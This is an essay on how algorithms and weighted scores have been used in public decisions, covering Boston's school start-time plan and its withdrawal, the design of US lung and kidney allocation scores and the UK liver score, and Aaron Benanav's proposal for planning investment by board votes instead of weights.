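A school bus carries children for one school at a time, but it can make several trips a morning if the schools open at different times. Suppose three schools need ten buses each. If they all open at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, ten may be enough, if each bus can get from one school to the first stop of its next trip in time. The cost of opening one school at 8:30 therefore depends on when the others open and where their pupils live.

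It also means that high schools can't leave the earliest slot unless other schools move into it or the district pays for more buses. CommonWealth Beacon called this a zero-sum game. Boston had last set its start times in 1990 and promised to rotate them every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor health and lower grades in teenagers.

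The district held a competition for a better system, and a team from MIT won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain how their first program plans the routes:

1. It assigns each child to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
2. It joins the stops into trips. For each school it prepares several sets of trips from the Pareto frontier, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides.
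3. It picks one set for each school so that buses can move easily between schools, and then gives every bus its itinerary.

The choice in the last step matters because the cheapest routes for one school may leave its buses in the wrong place for the next. In simulated districts, preparing two sets of trips per school instead of one improved the results by 20 per cent. In Boston the program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes planned by hand. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the autumn of 2017, which saved about $5 million a year and left the average ride at about 23 minutes. When the program could also change start times, its routes needed only 450 buses.

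### The goals and their weights

A second program chose the start times. It looked for the timetable that would

minimise Σ w(k) × c(k, S, t, S′, t′)

Here t is the start time of school S and t′ is the start time of school S′. c measures how badly that pair of times does on goal k, and w(k) is the weight the district gives the goal. The sum covers every goal and every pair of schools. For saving money, c is low when one bus can easily serve both schools. For fairness, the program can take the average c for two groups of schools and square the difference, so that one large gap counts for more than several small ones.

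With ten possible times for each of 120 schools, there would be 10^120 timetables, too many to check one by one. The program therefore starts with one timetable, adjusts a few schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements. If it adjusts three schools at a time, any timetable better than the final one must differ from it in the times of at least four schools. The "optimal" timetable was a very good one by the district's measure, but nobody had proved it was the best.

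The district drew its goals from meetings and a survey. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, better times for schools with many special-needs pupils, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to achieve these goals fairly. At the time, elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and poorer teenagers were more likely to start before 7:30.

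According to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the city's School Committee, 6,365 parents scored the possible start times from one to seven. They liked 8:00 to 8:30 best, but parents at the same school disagreed widely. One slide quoted a parent who suggested taking parents' preferences "largely off the table". The district more or less did so, and pleasing parents was not one of its main goals.

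The designers tried tens of thousands of combinations of goals and weights, and officials saw what satisfying more parents would cost. Best Practice AI reproduces Boston Globe figures for two of the timetables. One would have satisfied 56 per cent of parents, but required 935 buses and cost at least $33.5 million. The one officials chose would have satisfied 40 per cent, required 480 buses and saved at least $12 million. The first would have needed about 28 more buses for each extra percentage point of satisfied parents.

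### December 2017

On 6 December the School Committee unanimously approved the policy. The next evening the district published new times for 105 of its 125 schools. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2020), in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, estimated the extra saving at $12 million a year, while other estimates went as high as $18 million.

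Half of the changes were an hour or more. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. The Mendell elementary school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and end at 1:55. The Henderson School, which teaches disabled and non-disabled children together, would also open at 7:15, although the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils. One three-year-old there needed almost two hours to get ready in the morning and travelled with a nurse.

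More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and about 80 testified against it. Parents at a School Committee meeting carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". Five city councillors asked for a delay. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter quoted in Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), he admitted that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept using the new bus routes.

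Boston's parents, unlike couples under China's one-child limit, could petition, protest and go to the press without fear of punishment, so officials learned of their mistake before any child had to get up earlier.

### What the objective left out

The district set goals for each school's new hours but paid little attention to how much they differed from the old ones. Families had arranged jobs and childcare around the old times, and some had chosen a school for its hours. One mother told the Mission Hill Gazette that her children's father worked nights and saw them in the mornings before their 9:30 start.

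The survey could not have revealed these hardships, because parents reported only how much they liked each time, not what a change would do to them. The designers then rescaled the answers so that each parent's favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. A 7:15 start could therefore score 0 both for a parent who found it annoying and for one who would lose a job because of it.

The software could have taken disruption into account. Limiting change from the current times is first on the designers' list of goals the model could include. For instance, they could have penalised each change by its square, so that moving a school by 135 minutes counted 81 times as much as moving it by 15. But officials told the School Committee that their chosen goals had taken priority over "minimizing overall change in the system", according to an essay in The Regulatory Review by Ellen Goodman, a law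 professor at Rutgers.

Some costs also fell outside the district's budget. One father expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. If 6,000 families each paid $2,000 more a year, their bills would equal the $12 million saving. Other families would have gained from the earlier finish, so the true total could be higher or lower. The objective included only the district's money. Under the goal of fewer finishes after 4:00, a school that closed at 1:55 did as well as one that closed at 3:55.

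### Officials' goals and parents' consent

Goodman argues that the timetable failed because the district asked people about their values but gave them almost no contact with the model. Families couldn't see what a different weight would do, and the competition had not asked anyone to build a tool for that. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), she adds that unhappy families had no recourse. The district offered them letters for their employers and transfers to other schools but, as WBUR noted, did not offer to rerun the program for a single school.

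Parents complained that nobody had asked them about the actual times. Their complaint was only partly fair, since the survey covered every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30. But they had not seen the timetable when the committee voted, and wanting teenagers to sleep later does not mean agreeing to send a five-year-old to school at 7:15.

Bertsimas and colleagues overstate this agreement. They write that an algorithm lets leaders base decisions on a standard the community has agreed on and "not on the political whims of special interest groups". The community had at most agreed on a list of goals, and officials had set the weights. Calling objectors a special interest comes close to treating dissent as error, which is a step in the critics' argument. But in the same paper they call the protesting families' concerns legitimate and propose adding them to the model.

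### Who could afford to protest?

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, first opposed the timetable and later regretted its defeat. He had co-signed an article in the Boston Globe that blamed officials for the goals they had given the algorithm. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that the designers later showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, while about 15 per cent of families in the school system are white. He concluded that privileged families had defeated a plan that would have helped poorer ones.

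The figures on start times support him. Under the new timetable, about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the hour parents liked best. Under the old timetable, which stayed in place after the withdrawal, 39 per cent of white students started in that hour, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common slot.

His account also identifies a weakness in protest as a way of refusing a plan. Protesters need a free evening, someone to look after the children and some confidence that officials will listen. Parents who work night shifts may have none of these, however much a decision affects them. People who stand to lose are also more likely to turn up than people who stand to gain. Many parents of teenagers welcomed the later starts, but they mostly did so online. The survey had a similar bias, because response rates were lower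 at schools with more disadvantaged pupils.

Opposition to the plan extended beyond the people photographed protesting. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, issued with the Boston branch of the NAACP and an East Boston community group, argued that parents of colour would find it harder to adapt to a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55 because they were more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours. More than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would have started before 8:00 or after 9:00. The district's figure of 54 per cent is compatible with this because it covers students of all ages, including the teenagers who gained most. Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* reported that parents and teachers in Mattapan, a mostly Black neighbourhood, also objected to the disruption.

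Whether the plan was fairer therefore depends on whether fairness means equal start times or equal hardship. Ito is probably right that it shared out the popular hours more fairly, and the designers could measure start times. But nobody knew whether it shared out the hardship fairly. The designers admitted that the survey had too few responses from some schools to show whether poorer parents wanted different times for their younger children because of work.

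Ito also believes that parents would have accepted the timetable if they had understood its goals. Publishing the weights, as medicine has tried for donated organs, would have helped them understand. But parents who understand a tradeoff may still reject it if they lose by it. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) suggests that the algorithm "fueled the conflict and made the choices stark", because few parents had previously realised that later start times for high schools meant earlier ones for elementary schools.

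This case is awkward for the pluralists because Boston's officials had several goals and could see how much of one they would have to give up for another, yet that was not enough to make their choice acceptable. Pluralists can reply that only the officials saw most of the tradeoffs. The Globe published a simulation that let readers try different priorities, but only nine months after the withdrawal.

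### A second attempt in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin got another chance when San Francisco asked for help with the start times of its 133 schools. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, reports that this time they gave policymakers a spreadsheet where they could tick the limits they wanted. The program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, so officials could keep changing the limits and trying again. The city adopted new times in 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year.

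One experiment gives some support for working this way. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had language models play parents, principals and officials, each with hidden preferences about a ten-school timetable. Another model tried to find the timetable each character would like best. It succeeded 17 per cent of the time after one exchange and 65 per cent after a full conversation. But each conversation involved only one character, so the model never had to settle a dispute between characters.

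San Francisco's families were only mildly pleased, rating the new times 3.26 out of 5 on average in a survey described in *Surprise?* (2023). African American families gave them an average of 2.98. The circumstances were also easier than Boston's. Pupils were learning from home when the city chose the times, so their routines had already been disrupted. A new state law also required later starts for older pupils, so families could not insist on keeping the old timetable the way Boston's families had.

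## Organ allocation: a score with published weights

Boston's families learned how the weights in the school timetable would affect them only after the School Committee had voted. The Americans who decide how to allocate donated organs have usually published a proposed formula, simulated who would gain and lose, and asked for comments before changing anything. In *Voices in the Code*, David Robinson, who studies how governments use software, describes their longest argument, which was over kidneys.

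In a talk published by Data & Society, Robinson says that more than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and that about 15,000 a year get one from a deceased donor. A computer draws up a new ranking for each organ, although people call it a waiting list. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a national body under federal supervision, sets the rules for the ranking.

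### Ranking patients by years of life

The old kidney rules gave a lot of weight to waiting time. A young donor's kidney could therefore go to an old patient with few years left, while a young patient got an old donor's kidney and later needed another (Stanford HAI, *Evolution of an Algorithm*, 2020). In 2007 policymakers considered ranking patients largely by "life years from transplant". *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* (Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the predicted difference between a patient's lifespan with and without a transplant.

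This was close to optimising a single, attractive objective. The Sun Journal (2007) reported a forecast that patients would live an extra 11,457 years under the new scheme. Mark Stegall, the surgeon whose group prepared it, said that once the number had been presented, it was hard to "say we shouldn't try to achieve this". Critics of optimisation warn of this effect, in which anyone who objects seems to favour throwing away years of life.

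People objected anyway, partly because they could see who would lose. An independent registry that analyses transplant data simulated the plan, and Robinson recounts in Tech Policy Press' *Voices in the Code* that the published results showed far fewer older people getting kidneys. At a public meeting, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, was the first speaker who was neither a doctor nor a PhD. He argued that the plan penalised patients like him for looking after themselves, because healthy habits had delayed his need for a transplant and he would be older, and so ranked lower, when he needed one.

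Robinson raises another objection in the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among African Americans as among white Americans, partly because of poorer access to medical care. Poor care also tends to shorten a patient's predicted life after a transplant. A formula that maximises life years would rank people lower because the health system had already failed them.

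Doctors were divided too. A 2008 version combined life years with time on dialysis and the quality of the kidney. *Moving kidney allocation forward*, a paper by Freeman, Matas and colleagues giving the perspective of American transplant surgeons, reported no clear agreement on the life-years measure. The next proposal matched the best fifth of kidneys with the patients likely to live longest, and offered most of the others to people within 15 years of the donor's age. The federal government objected that using age so openly would break the Age Discrimination Act.

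Robinson dates the final rules to 4 December 2014, after more than a decade of debate. They still matched the best kidneys with the youngest and healthiest patients, but dropped the 15-year age bands and left everyone on the list with a chance of a transplant. John Friedewald, who chaired the kidney committee, defended the proposal behind them as a small change that would gain more than 8,000 years of life annually, according to Northwestern University's *Friedewald Helps Develop Proposed Changes to Kidney Transplantation Process* (2012). It is uncertain whether that estimate is comparable with the one from 2007, but if it is, the compromise kept about 70 per cent of the gain. Giving up the other 30 per cent secured older patients a place in the queue, but the original objective did not include that benefit, so by that measure the 30 per cent is only a loss.

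Robinson admires the result, though he calls democratic success "a hot mess". He warns that a score can work as a "moral anesthetic", because it is easier to tell a patient that someone else scored higher than to say that the other person's life mattered more. But he thinks numbers also help people make choices they could not otherwise face, and judging case by case has a poor record. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, had four dialysis machines and far more dying patients than they could treat. A committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose among the patients. Reports that it favoured men with families to support caused an outcry, and the committee closed. As Scott Alexander argued, such favouritism is easier to spot in a formula.

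### The UK's liver score

The life-years proposal counted all of a patient's remaining life, which favoured the young. In 2018 the UK began to allocate many donated livers by a similar measure, the Transplant Benefit Score, which worked against the young. It also compares predicted survival with and without a transplant, but only over the next five years.

Suppose a younger patient would live 8 years without a new liver and 40 with one, while an older patient would live 2 years without and 12 with. Over a lifetime the younger patient gains 32 years and the older one 10. Over the next five years the younger patient gains nothing, because they would survive that long anyway, and the older one gains 3. (The real score uses probabilities, so a younger patient's gain is small rather than zero.)

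Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Defenders of the score reply that older patients used to die more often while waiting, and that since 2018 deaths on the list have fallen and become more even across age groups. That is a good defence if the aim is to prevent deaths in the near future, but it doesn't address the case of a 30-year-old who faces years of serious illness and stands to gain decades of life. Whether the older or the younger patient should come first is a question about values, and the UK settled much of it by choosing a time horizon, a technical detail that few patients would think to question.

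### How the lung score works

Robinson told his Stanford audience that people in the kidney debate argued about age and race and paid less attention to geography. Each donor's organs went first to patients in the surrounding territory, and waiting times could differ twentyfold between territories. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because lungs donated just across the border in New Jersey would go to a less sick patient there.

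Policymakers replaced the territories with circles around the donor's hospital, but the circles still had hard boundaries. Under the lung rules of the time, a desperately ill patient 251 nautical miles away could rank behind a much healthier one at 249. On 9 March 2023 lungs became the first organ to move to "continuous distribution", which has no such boundaries. Every patient gets a score out of 100 for each organ offer, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original and current weights.

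| Group of criteria | What earns points | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Short expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | Long expected survival over five years | 25 | 23.6 |
| Candidate biology | Blood type, height or antibodies that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access | Joining the list before age 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
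| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

The score multiplies each weight by a rating between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. The ratings contain value judgments as well. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives the urgency rating of a patient who would live d days of the next year without a transplant:

r = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

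The curve is steepest for the sickest patients. At the 2023 weight, a drop in expected survival from 365 days to 265 adds about 1.5 points to a patient's score, and a drop from 200 to 100 adds 6.3. The rating for survival after a transplant rises in a straight line, so every extra day counts the same.

The new score also changed the balance between its two largest medical criteria, urgency and survival after transplant. The previous score gave urgency twice as much weight and counted only the first year of survival after the operation.

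### Choosing the weights in public

OPTN (2020) asked the public to help set the weights using the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare two criteria at a time, such as urgency and survival after transplant, and say how much more one matters than the other. With only two criteria, if people thought urgency three times as important as distance, urgency would get a weight of 75 and distance 25. With more criteria, the method calculates the weights that best fit all the answers.

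Preference exercises show what people value, but most participants can't know what a weight of 15 would do to patients. The lung committee therefore used the exercises for some weights and simulations for others. According to Valapour et al., several rounds of exercises led to weights of 15 per cent for biology and 20 per cent for patient access, though the final score raised patient access to 25 per cent. The researchers then simulated different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency to see how many people would die waiting and how long recipients would live.

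The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes an online tool that let anyone change the weights, see how the order of patients changed, and compare two candidates side by side.

### The blood type error

Patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors, but type O lungs can go to anybody. Type AB patients can use lungs from every donor, and type A patients can use lungs from 86 per cent of donors. Unless the rules protect type O patients, they must compete with everyone else for the only lungs they can use.

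The old rules protected patients with hard-to-match blood types by giving priority to those with the same blood type as the donor. The new score replaced this priority with a few points for biological factors, which simulations had suggested would be enough. In July 2023, four months after the launch, analysts found out why the simulations were wrong. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* states that the simulation had not screened out incompatible blood types, so simulated patients could apparently receive lungs that real patients could not have used.

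By then, transplant rates for type O patients had fallen. OPTN's board approved a correction on 22 September, and it took effect five days later. In the following three months, type O patients received 11.6 per cent more lung transplants, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*.

The consultation did not prevent the mistake, because a person moving sliders on a website would never have spotted it. Scheduled monitoring reports, published whether or not the news was good, limited the damage. The repair came two months after the mistake was diagnosed, which is quick compared with the decades in which China's leaders ignored the results from Yicheng, but many patients on the lung list cannot wait that long.

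### What happened to deaths and transplants

OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* compares the year before the new score with the year after it. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years (100 people each waiting for a year). Deaths and removals of patients who had become too sick for surgery fell by 29 per cent, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. More donors were becoming available, and a comparison of two years can't separate their effect from the score's. In the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Valapour, Masotti and colleagues count only deaths among adults, which fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 but rose to 16.2 in 2024. They suggest that the sickest patients got lungs quickly after the change, which left a healthier list for a while. Among the sickest group, the death rate fell from 214 in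 2015 to 136 in 2024, although much of that period came before the new score.

The gap between blood types remains wide. In 2024 type O patients received 271 transplants per 100 patient-years and type AB patients received 908, though death rates were similar for most blood types. With the height points, the shortest adults, under 150 cm, now get transplants faster than those between 150 and 160 cm, who have the highest death rate of any height group. Valapour and colleagues think the score may underestimate how hard it is to find lungs for people just over 150 cm.

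### Changing a weight in an emergency

Suppose two adults are waiting for the same lungs, and each would probably live 1,400 days of the five years after a transplant. Without one, Patient A would live 100 days and Patient B would live 200. Patient A is 700 nautical miles from the donor, and Patient B is 40. They have the same blood type, height and antibodies, so they get equal points for those factors.

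| Points | A, 2023 weights | B, 2023 weights | A, 2026 weights | B, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.7 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Survival after transplant | 19.2 | 19.2 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Efficiency | 5.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Total | 34.4 | 32.4 | 35.6 | 36.1 |

Under the 2023 weights A gets the first offer, and under the 2026 weights B does. Nothing about either patient has changed. The order flips when the weight on efficiency passes about 14 per cent. (Both halves of the table use the 2026 scale for distance, to isolate the effect of the weights.)

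The change came because hospitals were not always getting lungs in the order of the score. The organisations that recover organs can skip down the list when they fear an organ will go to waste, and the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) found that they had done so more often since 2023. In 2024 they placed about 15 per cent of lungs out of sequence. Lungs were also travelling much further. Over half of transplants involved at least 500 miles, compared with less than 15 per cent before. More hospitals were eligible for each organ, and each needs time to reply. One member of the lung committee calculated that going through the first 20 places could take 11 hours.

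HRSA had a serious point, because published weights mean little if the people placing the organs ignore them. But when the committee met on 17 November 2025, the problem was already shrinking without any change to the score. Simulations suggested that a weight of 15 per cent, with a steeper penalty for distance, would cut typical journeys by about 100 nautical miles and slightly increase deaths on the waiting list, though that increase was within the margin of error. Twelve members recommended no change for now, according to the OPTN (2025) minutes. When asked for a fallback in case the board insisted on a change, nine chose the 15 per cent option and three abstained.

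Three days later the board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). It took effect in May 2026. Public comment opened on 20 May, after the new weights were in use, and ran until 3 July (OPTN, 2026). The measure expires after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent.

The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, has joined an international society of transplant specialists in opposing the change. Neeraj Sinha, who works at one of the network's member institutions, argued in a public comment that a measure that took six months to introduce can't have been an emergency. Sinha also objected that the board made room for the five efficiency points by shrinking everything else in proportion. That cut the maximum for blood type from 5 points to 4.7, which reversed a little of what type O patients had gained in 2023. Sinha would have taken all five points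 from the 20 for children, who would still have outranked almost any adult.

The case for acting so fast looks weak, because compliance was improving and nobody had shown that the new weight would improve it further. The forecast of extra deaths is also uncertain. The episode is more worrying as a precedent, because the public weights, expert advice and simulation of the consequences did not oblige the board to wait. The expiry date is the strongest protection left, because it forces another vote.

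### The kidney reform on hold

Kidneys were supposed to get a score like the one for lungs. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2023) describes the committee adjusting possible weights with a team from MIT, looking at children, travel distances and patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025), by Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, discusses better tools for designing such policies. One co-author is Dimitris Bertsimas, who worked on Boston's timetable.

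The network paused the project in July 2025. According to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), the committee's chair told frustrated members that the project had been "shelved for now" and that they could reuse parts of it elsewhere. The pause was still in place when the committee met that November, so the network entered 2026 still allocating kidneys under an amended version of the 2014 rules. Meanwhile, the committee worked on a faster way to allocate hard-to-place kidneys.

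### Who decides what counts

The public exercises let people weigh the criteria, but experts had chosen most of them. Experts also choose the measurements behind the criteria, which can matter as much as any weight. For years, laboratories used a formula for kidney function that included the patient's race, which delayed when Black patients began to accrue waiting time. Debating how much waiting time should count would not have revealed this. In 2023 OPTN required hospitals to correct the records, and 21,119 patients gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The correction was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients. Robinson adds that a fair ranking does nothing for people who never get onto the list, and that many face barriers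 to joining it.

Few patients take part even when the process is open. Weimer and Wilk see promise in letting people with a stake in the kidney rules help write them, but most of those who did so were professionals. Robinson, who studied the subject for years, found that a few minutes with an insider could change his understanding of a document. A patient on dialysis has less time and fewer contacts than Robinson had. Patients can turn down an organ, but they can't turn down the ranking. They can improve their chances by joining lists in several places, but only if they can afford to travel.

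The score also adds up its criteria, so it can pass over a patient who does fairly well on all of them, as the council's formula did with project C. Lung patients are at least ranked again with every new donor, unlike the housing projects, because the council builds only once.

Organs are also an unusually easy case for setting weights in public. They are one kind of good with no legal market, and nearly everyone agrees that the purpose of allocating them is to keep people alive and well. The weights don't affect the number of lungs the way orders affect a factory's output. Policymakers could therefore argue about eight criteria without first settling what a good society looks like, so they didn't need Hayek's complete ethical code. Even so, the kidney rules took more than ten years, and a planner for a whole economy would have no such shared purpose to start from.

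## Benanav's proposal for an economy with many criteria

Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, has proposed a way to plan an economy without first agreeing on its purpose or setting weights for the criteria. He described it in two 2025 essays in the New Left Review, *Beyond Capitalism I* and *Beyond Capitalism II*. Elected boards would vote on which projects to fund, and computers would only supply information. The proposal is untested, and Benanav presents it as a framework with many details left open.

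### Profit, output and Otto Neurath

Benanav faults both capitalism and Soviet planning for serving a single criterion. Capitalist firms have to put profit first, and Soviet planners put output first. Benanav accepts that both systems achieved a lot this way. Average real incomes in the richest countries have risen about twentyfold since the 1820s, and from the 1930s to the 1950s the Soviet Union grew faster than any other large economy. But other things people wanted, such as clean air or pleasant work, were at best constraints on the main goal. Governments can add more such constraints, but they tend to cut social programmes when revenue is short.

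This diagnosis fits firms better than whole economies. A company may maximise profit, but the market economy as a whole "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything", as the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg wrote in 1991. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov quotes them in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, a reply to Benanav. Soviet planners never calculated a best plan either. Benanav's claim is easier to defend if he means only that profit or output usually took priority when values conflicted.

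Benanav takes his alternative from Otto Neurath, a Viennese philosopher and economist. Neurath ran army logistics in the First World War, when central administration was replacing monetary trade, and in 1919 he helped lead the movement to socialise industry in Bavaria. His ideas helped provoke Mises to start the socialist calculation debate.

Neurath held that values can't be measured in a common unit. A housing office in 1920s Vienna could build as many homes as possible, quickly and cheaply, or build fewer with more light, more green space and better sanitation. He thought no calculation could settle this, because people were uncertain about their values as well as the facts. He called the belief that every problem has one best solution "pseudorationalism".

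Neurath wanted a central office to draw up several complete plans for the economy, measured in homes, food and working hours instead of money. One plan might offer shorter hours and another a healthier environment. The public would debate the plans and vote. He also developed Isotype, a system of pictures that let people with little schooling compare the options.

Benanav agrees with Neurath about values but thinks the office could not have computed even one complete plan. He would have the public decide only about investment, meaning new buildings, equipment and ways of organising work. Investment makes up 15 to 25 per cent of activity in a mature economy, but it determines much of what the rest can produce later. Markets would handle everyday trade, so nobody would need to solve the enormous calculation that Soviet planners faced.

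### Credits and points

The system has two kinds of digital money. People receive credits as basic income and wages, and spend them on whatever they like. Firms use points to rent land and equipment, hire labour and buy supplies from each other. A firm that sells to consumers gets points in proportion to its share of consumer spending, while a school or clinic gets them according to the number of people it serves. Points expire, and nobody can exchange them for credits.

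Suppose the budget for consumer goods is 1 billion points a quarter, and shoppers spend 0.1 per cent of their credits at one chain of bakeries. The chain gets 1 million points. If it finds a way to cut its costs to 900,000, its workers can't take the other 100,000 home or use it to open more shops. They could spend it on better flour, or on extra staff so that everyone works shorter shifts. Professional bodies called Technical Associations set and pay their wages, so shorter shifts don't reduce their pay.

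Benanav presents the expiry of points as a strength because it leaves firms no reason to build up a surplus. But it also gives firms with points left at the end of a quarter a reason to buy things they don't need, a familiar problem with annual budgets in government departments.

The two currencies may also be hard to keep separate. The Soviet Union separated cash roubles for consumers from non-cash roubles for enterprises until the reforms of the late 1980s broke down the barrier. Benanav expects software to enforce the separation in his system. Software can block an exchange of points for credits, but it can't easily stop a firm from buying cars that its staff drive home. He would rely on evaluation committees, drawn by lot from workers, consumers and others, to notice when a firm spends too much on itself.

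### How a board would choose

In a set of conference slides, *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025), Benanav suggests that society set aside perhaps 20 per cent of its resources each year for investment. About twenty boards, each covering a sector such as energy, health care or education, would share this fund. Workers, users and local communities would elect the boards' members, possibly along with technical experts.

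The idea of boards owes much to the economist Pat Devine, who wanted them to negotiate until they agreed. In Devine's model, an industry can come to a halt if its board fails to agree. Benanav expects disagreement to be permanent, so his boards vote:

1. Firms submit proposals. They give the costs in points and describe the benefits in kind, such as cleaner air or less exhausting jobs.
2. Technical staff check the cost estimates, and the board rejects proposals that clearly cost more and deliver less than others.
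3. Members hear from experts and the public, then vote. The proposals with the most votes get money until the budget runs out.
4. If two proposals are incompatible, the board holds a run-off between them. Members who think a proposal would do lasting harm can start a veto procedure, and its supporters can revise it and try again in a later round.

Rejecting proposals that are worse on every criterion is uncontroversial, but it would not eliminate many. If two proposals differ on two unrelated criteria, there is an even chance that one is better on both. With ten unrelated criteria, the chance that one is better on all of them is 1 in 512. Real criteria are often correlated, so the chance would be somewhat higher, but the more values a board considers, the more it has to settle by voting.

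In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, a rebuttal to Morozov in The Ideas Letter, Benanav gives the example of an education board with 100 million points to invest in a year. A school could use its ordinary budget and staff time to try existing AI tools without asking the board. But an AI application written for the district's curriculum, with the hardware and technicians to run it everywhere, might require 20 to 30 million points, and funding it would mean not funding something else.

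The table adds three invented rivals and the votes of an imaginary board. The board has 21 members, who can each support as many proposals as they like.

| Proposal | Cost (million points) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to old schools | 40 | 17 |
| New nursery schools | 35 | 14 |
| AI application | 25 or 30 | 12 |
| Teacher training | 20 | 11 |

If the AI application costs 25 million, the first three proposals use up the budget and the training gets nothing. If it costs 30 million, the board can't afford it after the repairs and nurseries, and the training gets the money if the board then moves on to the next proposal. The votes are the same in both cases, so the staff who check the estimates have a good deal of influence over the result.

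In the first case, the board has also bought an application without training teachers to use it. Benanav says boards should consider how investments fit together, but voting on each project separately doesn't ensure that they will.

The system can still support projects that matter to several sectors. The public could set up a few temporary coordinating committees for large aims, such as a shorter working week, and each committee would pay for projects that served its aim. If a committee covered the whole cost of the AI application, the education board would still have to approve it, but could fund the other three proposals for 95 million points.

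What counts as an experiment and what counts as an investment will change as AI improves. Morozov mentions Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes software from instructions in ordinary language. With such a tool, a school could build some of the software it would once have had to ask a board to fund, though running an application across a district would still take hardware and staff.

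### Voting on projects in place of setting weights

Benanav objects to weights because people rarely know in advance how they rank their values, or even what "good work" means to them. He argues that experts who derive weights from a survey replace a political disagreement with their own judgment. Board members can support the same project for different reasons. One might want nurseries so that children learn more, and another so that parents can work.

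Voting can also reach compromises that a weighted score cannot. No weight would have led the council weighing housing against parkland to choose project C, which did fairly well on both. Suppose four of ten councillors rank the housing project, A, first, four rank the parkland project, B, first, and all eight rank C second, while the other two rank C first. In head-to-head votes, C beats A by six to four, and B by the same margin.

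But if each councillor votes only for a favourite and the top two go to a run-off, C is eliminated in the first round with two votes. The council then chooses A or B, as it would have with weights. Whoever sets the voting rules therefore has some of the power that would otherwise belong to whoever sets the weights. Benanav says the rules should favour broad approval, but he leaves the choice of rules open.

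Published weights have an advantage that he doesn't discuss. A lung patient can calculate a score and see how changing the weights would affect it. A firm whose proposal loses by one vote can listen to the debate, but it has no formula to check, and members may have had reasons they didn't give.

### The Data Matrix

The boards would get much of their information from the Data Matrix, a public digital record of how people and firms spend credits and points, with shoppers kept anonymous. It would also track pollution, working conditions and people's sense of well-being. Anyone could use it to explore what might happen if, for example, a city built denser public housing. It would show the effects side by side without combining them into one score. People could also petition to change what it measures. Benanav imagines carers rejecting time-and-motion studies of their work in favour of interviews.

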